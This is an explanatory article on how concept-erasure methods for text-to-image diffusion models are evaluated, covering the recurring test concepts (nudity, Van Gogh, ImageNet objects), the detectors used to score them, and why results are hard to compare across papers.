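# The standard test concepts of concept-erasure research and what they leave out

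## What concept erasure is and how it is tested

Concept erasure means changing a trained image generator, or steering it as it runs, so that it stops producing a chosen kind of content, such as nudity or pictures in the style of Van Gogh. These generators are text-to-image models, which make a picture from a written description called a prompt. Developers train them on billions of captioned images from the web, and *VisualErase* (2026), a paper on one erasure method, says that filtering such collections exhaustively is still difficult. As a result, the trained models can reproduce explicit images, copyrighted styles and the faces of real people.

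The target concept is the content to remove, and a retained concept is anything the model should still be able to draw afterwards. Tests need to cover both, because a model that could draw only grey squares would pass any test of whether nudity had been erased.

Concept erasure is closely related to machine unlearning, which tries to undo the influence of particular training examples, often for privacy reasons. In *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025) explain that unlearning starts from known data points, while erasure starts from a concept. Nobody can list the training images that taught a model what nudity looks like, for example. Erasure methods therefore assume, as Xie and colleagues state explicitly, that a model's internal representations keep concepts at least partly separate, so that one can be removed while related ones remain.

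### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Most erasure research uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 as its base model, the generator before erasure. Its design comes from Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. In training, a computer takes an image, adds random noise to it, and asks a neural network to predict the noise. Once the network does this well at every noise level, it can run the process in reverse: start from pure noise, predict the noise, remove some of it, and repeat until a picture is left. Rombach and colleagues made this affordable by working on a compressed version of the image, the latent, which a separate decoder expands into pixels at the end. Training minimises

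$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\rVert^2$$

where $z_t$ is the latent at noise level $t$, $\epsilon$ is the noise that went in, $c$ is the prompt in numerical form, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the prediction of a network with weights $\theta$. The formula is the average squared error of the guess.

A text encoder turns each word or piece of a word in the prompt into a vector. According to the model card, CompVis' *stable diffusion v1 1*, the first Stable Diffusion models use a fixed encoder taken from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The vectors then enter the noise-predicting network through its cross-attention layers, where each position in the half-finished picture produces a query and each prompt vector produces a key and a value. The better a query matches a key, the more of the corresponding value the layer mixes into that position. Two matrices,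 $W_K$ and $W_V$, compute the keys and values. Everything the prompt contributes passes through them, so they are an obvious place to intervene.

A network trained this way tends to follow its prompt rather loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they drop the prompt at random from some of the examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without. At generation time the network runs twice per step and the sampler combines the two predictions:

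$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{without}}+\alpha\,[\epsilon_{\text{with}}-\epsilon_{\text{without}}]$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{without}}$ is the network's prediction without the prompt, $\epsilon_{\text{with}}$ its prediction with the prompt, $\alpha$ the guidance scale, and $\tilde\epsilon$ the combined prediction that the sampler uses. At $\alpha=1$ the formula gives back the ordinary prompted prediction. Larger values exaggerate the prompt's effect, at the cost of less variety among the pictures. (Ho and Salimans write the same thing with a weight $w$, where $\alpha=1+w$.)

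The term in brackets isolates what the prompt adds at a given step. Reversing its sign moves the picture away from the prompt. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced ESD, an early and widely copied erasure method based on this reversal.

### Why erase, when one could retrain or filter

The direct solution would be to remove the offending images from the training data and train again. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 2.0 is the standard example. Gandikota and colleagues put its training time at 150,000 GPU-hours and tested it on 4,703 prompts known to elicit inappropriate pictures. A nudity detector flagged 417 images, about half the 796 it flagged for version 1.4. Users also complained of worse pictures, but retraining takes so much compute that it is hard to establish whether the filtering was the cause. Any fault discovered after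 training would also require another run.

Filtering the output takes far less work and may be enough for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but it does little for one that publishes the weights. The first Stable Diffusion release came with a safety filter, which users could switch off because the code was public. Gandikota and colleagues cite a tutorial on how to do this, supposedly in five seconds.

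Publishers of open weights have the strongest reason to want the content out of the model itself. *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), a statement from Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models, explains that other people can run an open model without safeguards, and that the publisher cannot recall the copies if a weakness turns up later. The company filters its training data, then fine-tunes the model in several rounds to suppress certain concepts, and also supplies filters. It reports that the fine-tuning removed 77 to 98 percent of the vulnerabilities that outside testers had found in earlier versions. Those tests covered only non-consensual intimate images and sexual images of children, and they did not measure how easily someone could train the content back in.

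The EU's AI Act now also bans AI-generated intimate images made without consent, and child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Providers may place systems on the EU market only if the systems have adequate technical safeguards against such material (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026).

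Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, collect many attacks that get around erasure, some of them using strings of text that mean nothing to a human reader. Gandikota and colleagues had written that users could not circumvent their method even with access to the model's weights.

### Three families of method

Kim and Qi sort erasure methods into three families. Fine-tuning methods continue the model's training with a new objective until a prompt for the target concept produces something else. Closed-form weight edits calculate new values for a few matrices, usually $W_K$ and $W_V$, by solving a least-squares problem instead of training. Generation-time methods leave the weights unchanged and steer the model by adjusting the guidance, the prompt's vectors or the prompt's wording.

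Methods in the first two families often teach the model to draw an anchor concept in place of the target. For example, "painting" might replace "Van Gogh". The boundaries between families are not sharp. Kim and Qi classify the method MACE as closed-form editing, while Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) classify it as training-based in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*.

The families differ widely in speed. Sun and colleagues report that erasing a hundred celebrities takes 1,800 seconds with ESD and 4.3 seconds with their own closed-form edit. Steering needs no change to the weights, but, as with the safety filter, anyone who has the weights can run the model without it.

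### One test from start to finish

The nudity experiment by Gandikota and colleagues has all the parts of a standard test. They fine-tuned a base model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, for 1,000 steps to erase the target concept, "nudity", using only training images that the model generated itself. For this target, they changed the weights outside the cross-attention layers because those weights help form a visual concept even when the prompt does not name it.

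An explicit prompt names the target, and an implicit prompt describes or suggests it without naming it. Gandikota and colleagues used Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), the set of 4,703 prompts mentioned above, which real users wrote and many of which are implicit. They generated one image per prompt and ran a detector, a classifier that decides whether an image contains the target, on every image. Their detector was NudeNet, a network that looks for exposed body parts. It found them in 796 of the base model's images and 134 of the erased model's, so the detection rate, the share of images in which the detector finds the target, fell from about 17 percent to about 3 percent. NudeNet found no nudity in about five in six of the base model's images, so the erased model's rate means little without the base model's rate for comparison.

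The other half of the test measures what the model can still do. Gandikota and colleagues generated pictures for 30,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with descriptions, and computed two numbers that appear in nearly every paper in the field.

CLIP score measures how well a picture fits a text, with a higher score meaning a better fit. CLIP turns the picture and the text into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues proposed the score for grading image captions in *CLIPScore* (2021). They set negative values to zero and multiply the rest by 2.5. They found the score weaker on news captions, where a reader needs to know more than the picture shows. Erasure researchers look for low scores in some tests and high scores in others. Sun and colleagues, for example, want a low score for "a painting in the style of"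 an erased artist and a high score for COCO captions.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images rather than individual images. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to measure how closely generated images resemble real ones. A network trained to recognise objects converts each image into a list of features, and FID is the distance between the two sets in the average and spread of those features. Lower is better, and zero means that the average and spread are the same for both sets.

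Erasing nudity barely changed the model's CLIP score on COCO captions, which fell from 0.1592 to 0.1585, and slightly improved its FID, from 14.50 to 13.68 (lower is better). Gandikota and colleagues suggest that FID improved because COCO contains no nudity, so the erased model's images may be closer to the reference photographs. Such small differences in CLIP score are hard to interpret. Real photographs scored 0.1561 in the same experiment, below every model in the comparison.

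CLIP scores and FID are both hard to compare between papers. For the same base model, also on COCO captions, Sun and colleagues report a CLIP score of 26.56, which is plainly on a different scale. FID depends on the reference set. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025), a benchmark for erasure methods, uses 40,504 COCO photographs. Sun and colleagues use "the original images", apparently the base model's own output, since they list no FID for the base model. FID against photographs measures realism, while FID against the base model's output measures how much the images have changed, so an erased model could do well on one and badly on the other.

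Both numbers also average over thousands of ordinary scenes, which can hide damage. Gandikota and colleagues therefore tested 1,000 images of each of ten kinds of object. At the strength that removed 83 percent of the nudity, a classifier's accuracy on the objects fell by 7 percent, a loss that the COCO figures did not show. At three times that strength, the method removed 88 percent of the nudity and accuracy fell by 14 percent. At ten times, it removed 92 percent and accuracy fell by 34 percent.

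Some researchers fold the two halves of the test into one figure. For objects, Sun and colleagues take the harmonic mean

$$H=\frac{2}{\frac{1}{1-e}+\frac{1}{s}}$$

where $e$ is the classifier's accuracy on the erased class and $s$ its accuracy on the classes that should remain. A harmonic mean stays low if either part is low. The untouched base model, which retains nearly everything and erases nothing, gets 3.8 out of 100, and the method of Sun and colleagues gets 97.

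### From one target to the next

A test like this yields a result for one target. Gandikota and colleagues also erased ten object classes one at a time, with the same method, and their results show how much depends on the choice. For each class they generated 500 images from the prompt "an image of a" followed by the class name, and let a standard image classifier act as detector. These are four of the ten classes, with the average over all ten:

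| Erased class | Detection rate before | Detection rate after | Accuracy on the other nine, before | Accuracy on the other nine, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French horn | 99.6% | 0.4% | 75.8% | 49.4% |
| Garbage truck | 85.4% | 10.4% | 77.4% | 51.5% |
| Parachute | 98.0% | 23.8% | 76.0% | 65.4% |
| Church | 73.8% | 54.2% | 78.7% | 71.6% |
| Average of ten | 78.2% | 12.6% | 78.2% | 63.2% |

A paper that tested only one object could have reported near-perfect erasure or near-failure, depending on the object. Erasing the French horn worked almost perfectly but badly damaged the model's ability to draw other objects. Erasing the church mostly failed, because the model stopped drawing crosses but kept drawing the buildings. All ten targets are concrete objects with a fairly consistent appearance, and the classifier already had a category for each.

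Wei and colleagues reviewed the papers that propose erasure methods and found that all but two tested between 7 and 20 concepts. Sun and colleagues' method can erase a hundred celebrities at once, but these targets are all of one kind, and the researchers list relational and compositional concepts among the things that still need work. It is therefore unclear how well a good score on a few targets predicts performance on others.

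## Which concepts are tested and where they came from

Papers on concept erasure test few concepts, and mostly the same few. For the EMMA benchmark, Wei and colleagues counted the test concepts in nine papers that propose methods and in eleven benchmarks, EMMA included. They sorted the concepts into five domains: objects, celebrities, art styles, unsafe content and copyrighted material. These are their figures for the nine methods, under the usual abbreviations:

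| Method | Year | Objects | Celebrities | Styles | Unsafe content | Copyrighted material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CA | 2023 | under 5 | none | none | none | 4 |
| ESD | 2023 | 10 | none | 5 | 1 | none |
| FMN | 2024 | under 10 | under 5 | under 5 | 1 | none |
| UCE | 2024 | 10 | none | 1,000 | 1 | none |
| MACE | 2024 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 1 | none |
| SPM | 2024 | 6 | none | 2 | 1 | none |
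| TRCE | 2025 | none | none | none | 7 | none |
| SAGE | 2025 | none | none | 2 | 7 | none |
| PGCE | 2026 | none | none | 3 | 7 | 3 |

Five of the six papers from 2023 and 2024 test one unsafe concept, usually nudity, and the sixth tests none. The UCE paper tests 1,000 styles but only one unsafe concept. The three later papers test seven, the categories of I2P: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity.

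The eleven benchmarks vary more in how many unsafe concepts they include. Three include none, five include one to three, and the other three include more, up to twelve.

### Five more papers from 2026

Five other method papers from 2026 mostly go back to the older pattern. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, erase nudity, Van Gogh's style and churches, which they present as representative of sensitive content, styles and objects. *VisualErase* has the singer Taylor Swift where *AEGIS* has the church. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HOSE*, erase nudity and violence together, then Van Gogh, then five objects one at a time. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026), in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, wanted more variety within each category. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, wanted to erase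 many concepts at once, and chose 64. The targets in their main experiments were:

| Paper | Month | Unsafe content | Styles | People | Objects, characters and products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | January | "nudity", "naked", "erotic", "sexual" | none | 30 celebrities | 30 ImageNet classes |
| Li and colleagues | February | nudity | Van Gogh | none | church |
| Chatthee and colleagues | October | "naked person" | Van Gogh, Picasso, Monet, Pollock | Barack Obama, Rihanna, Margot Robbie, David Beckham | Mickey Mouse, R2D2, Grumpy Cat, MacBook |
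| *VisualErase* | October | nudity | Van Gogh | Taylor Swift | none |
| *HOSE* | November | nudity with violence | Van Gogh | none | English springer, cassette player, church, parachute, tench |

All five papers test nudity and four test Van Gogh. One tests violence, and none tests hate, harassment, self-harm or illegal activity. PGCE, from the EMMA count, brings the number of method papers from 2026 to six, and it is the only one that covers all seven I2P categories. Six papers are too few to establish a trend, but they show that the move to seven categories was not universal.

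Counts like these are also rough. Tu and colleagues took their four words for pornographic content from the MACE paper, which Wei and colleagues list as testing only one unsafe concept. Wei and colleagues also list no styles for CA, although Gong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, followed CA's documentation when they used it to erase styles. Gong and colleagues' own method, RECE, is hard to count because the only unsafe concept in the main text is nudity, but they erase eleven terms at once in an appendix, including "hate", "violence" and "suicide".

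### Nudity: one category out of seven

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues introduced I2P in 2022 together with Safe Latent Diffusion, a method that steers a model away from a list of unsafe concepts as it generates images. They designed I2P to measure how often Stable Diffusion produces inappropriate pictures of any of the seven kinds, not to test for nudity alone.

The narrowing is already visible in the 2023 ESD paper. Gandikota and colleagues used Safe Latent Diffusion as a comparison, but replaced its list of safety concepts with the one concept they were erasing. Their nudity test included the prompts about hate, violence and self-harm, but counted only exposed body parts, so a gory picture of fully clothed people would have passed. Including those prompts probably also helps explain why the detector found no nudity in most of the base model's images.

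Gong and colleagues used the same prompts and scoring method. To test whether attackers could bring nudity back, they used a smaller set of 143 I2P prompts from the developers of the UnlearnDiff attack, who had kept only prompts with a NudeNet score above 0.75. Prompts from the other six categories therefore remained only if they also involved nudity.

Even "nudity" is narrower than the word suggests. Gong and colleagues generated 60 images from the prompt "nudity" with the unmodified base model, and NudeNet detected 89 female body parts and one male. They suspect this imbalance carries over into erasure, because most methods they tested removed female nudity more thoroughly than male nudity. Chatthee and colleagues erase "naked person" and check six phrases, including "naked man" and "nude woman", so their test could reveal such a gap.

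### Styles: from living artists to Van Gogh

Styles became test concepts because artists objected to being imitated. Users had found that adding "in the style of" and an artist's name to a prompt could produce convincing imitations, and in January 2023 several artists sued the makers of Stable Diffusion. Gandikota and colleagues cite the lawsuit and chose five targets that people had reported the model imitating: the artists Kelly McKernan, Thomas Kinkade, Tyler Edlin and Kilian Eng, and the series *Ajin: Demi-Human*.

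A user study also checked that the base model could imitate the artists before erasure. Thirteen participants each saw five real works by an artist plus one further image, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made it. Genuine works by the artist averaged 3.85. The base model's imitations averaged 3.21, slightly above the 3.16 for genuine works by a similar artist, though with thirteen participants that gap means little. After erasure with ESD, the average for imitations fell sharply to 1.12.

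Van Gogh was not one of the five modern targets, but Gandikota and colleagues used him to illustrate how the choice of layers affects the result. Changing only the cross-attention weights removed his style when the prompt named him, while changing the other weights also removed parts of his style from other artists' pictures. A year later, Gong and colleagues used prompts for ten artists (the five modern targets plus Van Gogh, Picasso, Rembrandt, Warhol and Caravaggio) and erased two of them, Van Gogh and McKernan. Of these ten, *AEGIS*, *VisualErase* and *HOSE* use only Van Gogh.

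The standard test of a protection for working artists now uses Van Gogh, who died in 1890. He is among the most reproduced painters in the world, and the model's training data presumably contains far more of his work, and of imitations of it, than of Tyler Edlin's. That difference could affect how easy each style is to erase, so success with Van Gogh is weak evidence that a method would work for Edlin.

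### Objects: ten classes that are easy to recognise

Gandikota and colleagues included objects to test whether their method could remove a whole class of things, not because anyone had complained about images of them. They took ten classes, which they describe as "easily identifiable", from Imagenette, a subset of the ImageNet photograph collection: church, parachute, garbage truck, French horn, tench (a freshwater fish), English springer, cassette player, chain saw, gas pump and golf ball.

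Targets such as golf balls have advantages in an experiment. They offend no one, they have almost no synonyms and no disputed cases, and a reader can see at a glance whether a picture contains one.

Later methods leave little room for improvement on this test. Gong and colleagues report an average detection rate of 2.6 percent for UCE and 0.3 percent for their own method, compared with 12.6 percent for ESD. Their method also lowered the rate for the church, which is hard to erase, to 2.0 percent. They adjusted the erasure strength for each class, making it stronger for the church and the garbage truck and weaker for the parachute, the golf ball and the English springer, and for five classes they left UCE's result unchanged. Differences between methods that all score close to zero on the ten classes are hard to interpret, especially when researchers have adjusted the settings to each class.

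### How one paper's choice becomes the next one's

Some researchers say that they took their targets from earlier work. Gong and colleagues focused on nudity to match the setup in the main ESD paper, and because nudity is a classical example of an inappropriate concept. Li and colleagues chose nudity, a style and an object "following previous work", and cite two earlier papers. In other cases, the reuse is evident from the targets. *HOSE* describes its five objects as diverse classes from ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, and all five are among ESD's ten.

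Papers reuse the same test concepts mainly because a new method has to beat the old ones, and that is easiest to test on targets for which old results exist. For objects, Gong and colleagues compared their method only with ESD and UCE, since no other method's paper had included object removal. Their figures for the base model and for ESD are identical, class by class, to those Gandikota and colleagues had published. Li and colleagues limited their style comparison to methods whose papers had reported results for Van Gogh.

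The availability of erased models affects the choice of test concepts as much as published numbers do. *VisualErase* compares its method with others that had public code or a ready-made erased model for the target, and the competitors vary by target because not every erased model is available. A researcher testing "harassment" instead would have to run every competing method from scratch, and readers might then wonder whether the competitors had been set up properly. Existing code has a similar effect. Chatthee and colleagues built their method on ESD's code and also reimplemented a competitor on it.

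Researchers also keep using old base models so that they can compare their results with earlier work. Li and colleagues cite thirteen earlier papers as precedent for using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. *HOSE*, from November 2026, still uses version 1.4 throughout to allow a fair comparison with existing methods. Chatthee and colleagues ran their main comparison on version 1.4 too, but also applied their method to FLUX, a more modern generator.

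Sharing test concepts is reasonable, because if every team picked its own, nobody could tell whether a better score came from a better method or an easier concept. But results on the shared test are only partly comparable. For the same base model and prompts, Gandikota and colleagues report 796 images with exposed body parts, Gong and colleagues report 646 body parts, and *HOSE* reports 560. The last two use different detection thresholds.

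### What the base model can draw

Researchers also select targets that the base model draws reliably. Tu and colleagues, who did this most systematically, had Stable Diffusion 1.4 make pictures of every class in ImageNet and kept the 130 classes that a classifier recognised best, 30 to erase and 100 to retain. The classifier correctly classified 97.37 percent of the pictures in those classes. They also sampled 130 celebrities, whom a face detector identified in 86.75 percent of the pictures.

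Tu and colleagues left styles out altogether. Many earlier papers had taken artists from a public database of styles that Stable Diffusion 1.4 can replicate, so these artists were already selected for what the model could draw. Even so, Tu and colleagues found that, apart from a few famous styles such as Van Gogh's and Monet's, the quality depended heavily on the random starting noise and most attempts were unsatisfactory.

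That may be too harsh. Two other papers used the same kind of classifier, trained to tell 129 styles apart. It recognised Van Gogh in 76 percent of the base model's pictures in *VisualErase*, and averaged about 68 percent across the 40 styles in EMMA. If the base model could produce only a couple of styles well, the gap between Van Gogh and the average should be wider. The classifier may credit pictures with a style that a person wouldn't see in them, or Tu and colleagues may have set a high bar for quality. Either way, Van Gogh is a safe choice for a team that wants a clear result, which may explain his continued use as a test concept better than any concern about copyright.

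Wei and colleagues filtered the celebrities in EMMA in a similar way. They started with the 2,300 people GIPHY's celebrity detector recognises, drew 300 at random, discarded those Stable Diffusion could not generate reliably, and picked 50 by hand to balance gender and ethnicity.

A good argument for such filters is that if a model cannot draw a person in the first place, an erasure method will get a perfect score for doing nothing. In the ESD experiment, for example, the classifier recognised the cassette player in only 15.6 percent of the base model's pictures, so the fall to 0.6 percent is weak evidence of how well the method works.

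It is less clear whether the filters make the tests too easy, since a subject that the model draws correctly every time might be harder to remove than one it can barely draw. But the filters certainly make the targets less varied, because a target passes only if one word reliably produces one recognisable kind of picture. A method that depends on this link is therefore never tested on a target without it. A category like harassment could fail such a filter even though the model produces harassing images quite often, because no single word reliably produces them.

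### Longer lists of nameable things

Researchers have added more targets since 2023, mostly people and brands. The MACE paper included 100 celebrities in 2024. Chatthee and colleagues object that an earlier method, SUMA, was tested on only three celebrities, all white men, and one artistic style, Van Gogh's. Their own list has two female and two male celebrities, four painters, and a category for characters and products. EMMA adds 30 company logos, and the earlier CPDM benchmark has 200 copyrighted items.

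These additions address real complaints, since people have an interest in their own likeness and companies in their trademarks. The additions also correct an obvious bias, because a method that works on three white men might fail on other faces.

But the new targets, like the old ones, have names that a prompt can include and appearances that a detector can learn. Often the list of targets comes directly from a detector or from data used to train one. In EMMA, the objects are 79 of the categories labelled in the COCO photographs, the celebrities come from GIPHY's detector, and the logos come from the LogoDet-3K collection. Wei and colleagues kept logos with more than 1,500 example images and asked ChatGPT for the most recognisable brands in each sector.

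Ready-made lists also determine what researchers can check after erasing a concept. Chatthee and colleagues used 50 celebrities and 50 styles to test whether removing one damages others like it. They did not run that test for nudity or for characters and products, because no standard set of comparable concepts exists for those categories.

Little of this growth has been in unsafe content. In the EMMA count, the benchmark with the most unsafe targets is EraseBench, with twelve. EMMA itself has 206 targets: 79 objects, 50 celebrities, 40 styles, 30 logos and the seven I2P categories. All hate content counts as one target, as does the Converse logo.

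## How a detector decides that a concept is gone

Erasure researchers rarely check thousands of images by hand, so the detection rates they report depend on the program that does the checking. Most papers use one or more of four detectors: NudeNet for nudity, an ImageNet classifier for objects, a style classifier for painters, and Q16 for other inappropriate content.

### What the four detectors learned

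NudeNet, which was trained on real-world photographs, marks body parts in a picture and gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1. The version that Gandikota and colleagues used has 16 classes, some for covered parts and some for exposed ones, and they counted nine exposed classes. NudeNet has no class for sexual scenes between clothed people. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared eight image-safety classifiers and found that NudeNet and two similar tools often missed nudity in an artistic style, though they rarely missed realistic nudity.

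The usual detector for objects is a network trained on ImageNet. It gives each class a probability, and researchers take the most probable class as the label. The network has no "none of these" class, so a picture of something outside its classes still gets a label. In *VisualErase*, for example, the classifier often labeled fishing scenes, blurred objects and generic fish as "tench". *VisualErase* therefore shows its tench results as pictures and gives no detailed scores.

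The style classifier comes from the developers of the UnlearnDiff attack. It was trained first on ImageNet and then on WikiArt, a collection of paintings. *VisualErase* counts a picture as a Van Gogh only if "Van Gogh" is the classifier's top label. A picture that keeps Van Gogh's swirling sky but scores slightly higher for Monet would therefore count as a completely successful erasure.

Q16 classifies an image as inappropriate or not. It is named after the question about offensive content in a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets. *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (2022) describes how its developers started from CLIP and searched for two text vectors, one for each label, that best separated the images in SMID, a collection of photographs with moral ratings. They used at most 1,506 training images. A new image gets the label whose vector is closer to it.

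"Inappropriate" therefore means whatever the SMID raters judged morally bad, which according to Qu and colleagues includes harm, inequality and degradation but not sexual content. Q16's output does not distinguish among these, and papers interpret it differently. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) takes a positive answer to mean violence or blood, while *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses Q16 for all six non-sexual categories of I2P. If a model stopped drawing gore and drew degrading scenes instead, its Q16 score might not change.

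### What counts as nudity

Researchers who use NudeNet still have to decide which body parts count and how confident the detector must be. *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the method TICoE, counts nine exposed classes, including feet, armpits, belly and male breast, at a confidence of 0.6 or more. *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a threshold of 0.45 for several sets of adversarial prompts and counts six classes: female breast, male breast, buttocks, anus, and female and male genitalia.

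For a photograph of a woman doing yoga barefoot in a sports top and shorts, with her arms raised, NudeNet might give scores of 0.8 for exposed armpits, 0.7 for an exposed belly and 0.65 for exposed feet. The TICoE rule would count three instances of nudity in the picture, while the six-class rule would count none because those body parts aren't on its list. The TICoE paper itself presents yoga as a harmless scene that the model should still be able to generate after erasure.

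The rules can also disagree the other way round. If the picture showed a bare breast in soft focus, and the detector found the breast with a confidence of 0.5 and nothing else, only the six-class rule would count the picture as nude.

Some papers use more than one rule. Zhang and colleagues also describe a seven-class rule, which leaves out the male chest, for an older version of NudeNet. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) counts bare buttocks in its adversarial tests but not on I2P.

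Thresholds vary just as much. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* uses 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.6 for FLUX, both to match earlier work, and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* uses 0.8 to reduce false alarms. *GEM* (2026) uses 0.6 to score images but 0.2 to censor the ones it prints, so readers may see black boxes on images that the paper counts as safe.

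### Why some papers use vision-language judges

A vision-language model answers written questions about a picture. Some researchers use these models to check for a concept because older detectors recognize only a fixed list of classes. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) replaces NudeNet and Q16 with Qwen3-VL because neither detector adequately handles categories such as propaganda or self-harm. *GEM* uses Google's Gemini for concepts such as the cartoon character Pikachu, for which no established classifier exists.

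NudeNet also raises false alarms. When *VisualErase* tested its own erased model with the UnlearnDiff attack, NudeNet flagged nudity in 36 of 118 cases, while the paper's own judge flagged none. *VisualErase* traced NudeNet's false alarms to censor-like blurs, male torsos, covered people, suits of armour and puppets.

Their judge uses LlavaGuard, a vision-language model for image safety, to check whether explicit anatomy is recognisable and whether the picture as a whole is a nude. It also uses NudeNet's confidence when the result of the first check is not clear enough. The researchers set the thresholds on 83 labelled images, where the judge raised no false alarms but missed four of the 19 nude images. They report no accuracy on a separate labelled set, so the judge may do worse on new images.

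The change of detector also helps the paper's own method, *VisualErase*. Under the UnlearnDiff attack, it ranks fourth among the erasure methods when NudeNet is the detector, behind SalUn, AdvUnlearn and STEREO, but joint first when the judge is used instead. The new rule counts a strong blur over the body as successful erasure, and *VisualErase* sometimes produces such blurs. This rule is defensible, since nobody can recognise the anatomy, but it changes the definition of erasure. The paper reports both sets of results.

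Lee and colleagues use another judge, InternVL2.5, which rates each image from 1 to 5 for safety. The judge's instructions cover gore, hate and illegal activity as well as nudity, so a bad rating in a nudity test may be due to something other than nudity. In one printed example, the judge gave a nude statue the worst possible rating. The wording of the instructions can also affect the results. Qu and colleagues found that the overall score of OpenAI's GPT-4V ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 across three versions of the instructions.

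Replacing the detector is reasonable, but only human labels can show whether the replacement is better. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) includes such a check for a nudity detector, using 300 easily recognisable nude images and their harmless counterparts from each source. Even on these images, the detector missed exposed body parts and wrongly reported others.

### Detectors are worse at hate and harassment

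The comparison by Qu and colleagues covers about 10,000 images, roughly half from the web and half AI-generated, in eleven categories of harm. They report F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged images that are really unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe images that the classifier flags). A perfect classifier scores 1. These are the results for five of the eight classifiers, with a dash where a classifier does not cover the category:

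| Classifier | Sexual content | Hate | Harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 0.624 | – | – |
| Q16 | – | 0.533 | 0.475 |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.738 | – | 0.449 |
| LLaVA | 0.780 | 0.210 | 0.189 |
| GPT-4V | 0.847 | 0.423 | 0.681 |

Q16's score for hate was the highest of any classifier, but it was still lower than the lowest score for sexual content, which was NudeNet's. An erasure test has to judge AI-generated images, and on those alone Q16 scored only 0.336 for hate and GPT-4V 0.254. Both classified 58 hateful images as safe, including some with a tattooed swastika or a well-known antisemitic caricature.

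Part of the gap may arise because F1 falls when unsafe images are rare, since false alarms then make up more of what a classifier flags. The error rates for Q16 and GPT-4V imply that only about one in six images in the hate category was hateful. If the sexual category had a larger share of unsafe images, its scores would be higher for that reason alone. The labels are also uncertain, because the annotators agreed only moderately on what was unsafe (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement).

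Later work suggests that training matters more than the category. In *SafeVision* (2025), GPT-4o scores 0.62 for hate and 0.79 for sexual content, while the paper's own purpose-trained model scores 0.92 and 0.84. These scores come from the paper's own test set, which probably favours its model. *SingGuard* (2026) also reports a high average, 0.91 over six image tests, for a purpose-trained model. An older safety model in the same comparison, LlamaGuard3-Vision, scores 0.83 on pornography, 0.65 on hateful memes, 0.19 on violence and almost zero on weapons.

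General vision-language models can also be unreliable at detecting nudity. In *SafeVision*, InternVL2.5, the model family that Lee and colleagues chose, scores only 0.35 for sexual content, lower than its 0.46 for hate.

### Does a lower detection rate mean the concept is gone?

When psychologists test for something that no instrument can read directly, such as anxiety, they ask whether the test has construct validity, meaning whether its score measures what the test is named for. The same question applies to a "nudity" score that includes armpits in its count.

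A fall in the detection rate shows that the features the detector responds to have become rarer. The content may be gone, or it may have taken a form that the detector misses. Qu and colleagues tested this by turning realistic sexual and violent photographs into oil paintings with Stable Diffusion. They removed by hand any versions whose content had changed, and ran NudeNet, Q16 and a third detector on the rest. The detectors generally caught fewer images as the painting effect grew stronger. An erasure method that only made its pictures look more like paintings could therefore lower its detection rate without removing any nudity.

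The detection rate can also fall because the images have become useless. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* points out that a low rate does not show whether the image still depicts the scene in the prompt.

Even a crude detector allows a fair comparison if its errors affect all methods about equally. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* defends the comparisons in its tables on the grounds that every method faces the same detector and threshold, but this alone does not ensure that the errors affect each method equally.

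*ScaleErasure* (2026) lists NudeNet's detections on I2P by body part, which makes this testable. The table below gives the total for all nine exposed classes and the total for the six classes in the rule from *Minimalist Concept Erasure*, which leaves out armpits, belly and feet. ESD-u is the version of ESD that changes weights outside the cross-attention layers, and ESD-x is the version that changes weights inside them.

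| Model | All nine classes | Six explicit classes |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1,042 | 331 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 744 | 225 |
| UCE | 646 | 358 |
| RECE | 549 | 294 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 474 | 167 |
| ESD-x | 466 | 165 |
| ESD-u | 296 | 91 |
| *ScaleErasure* | 182 | 47 |

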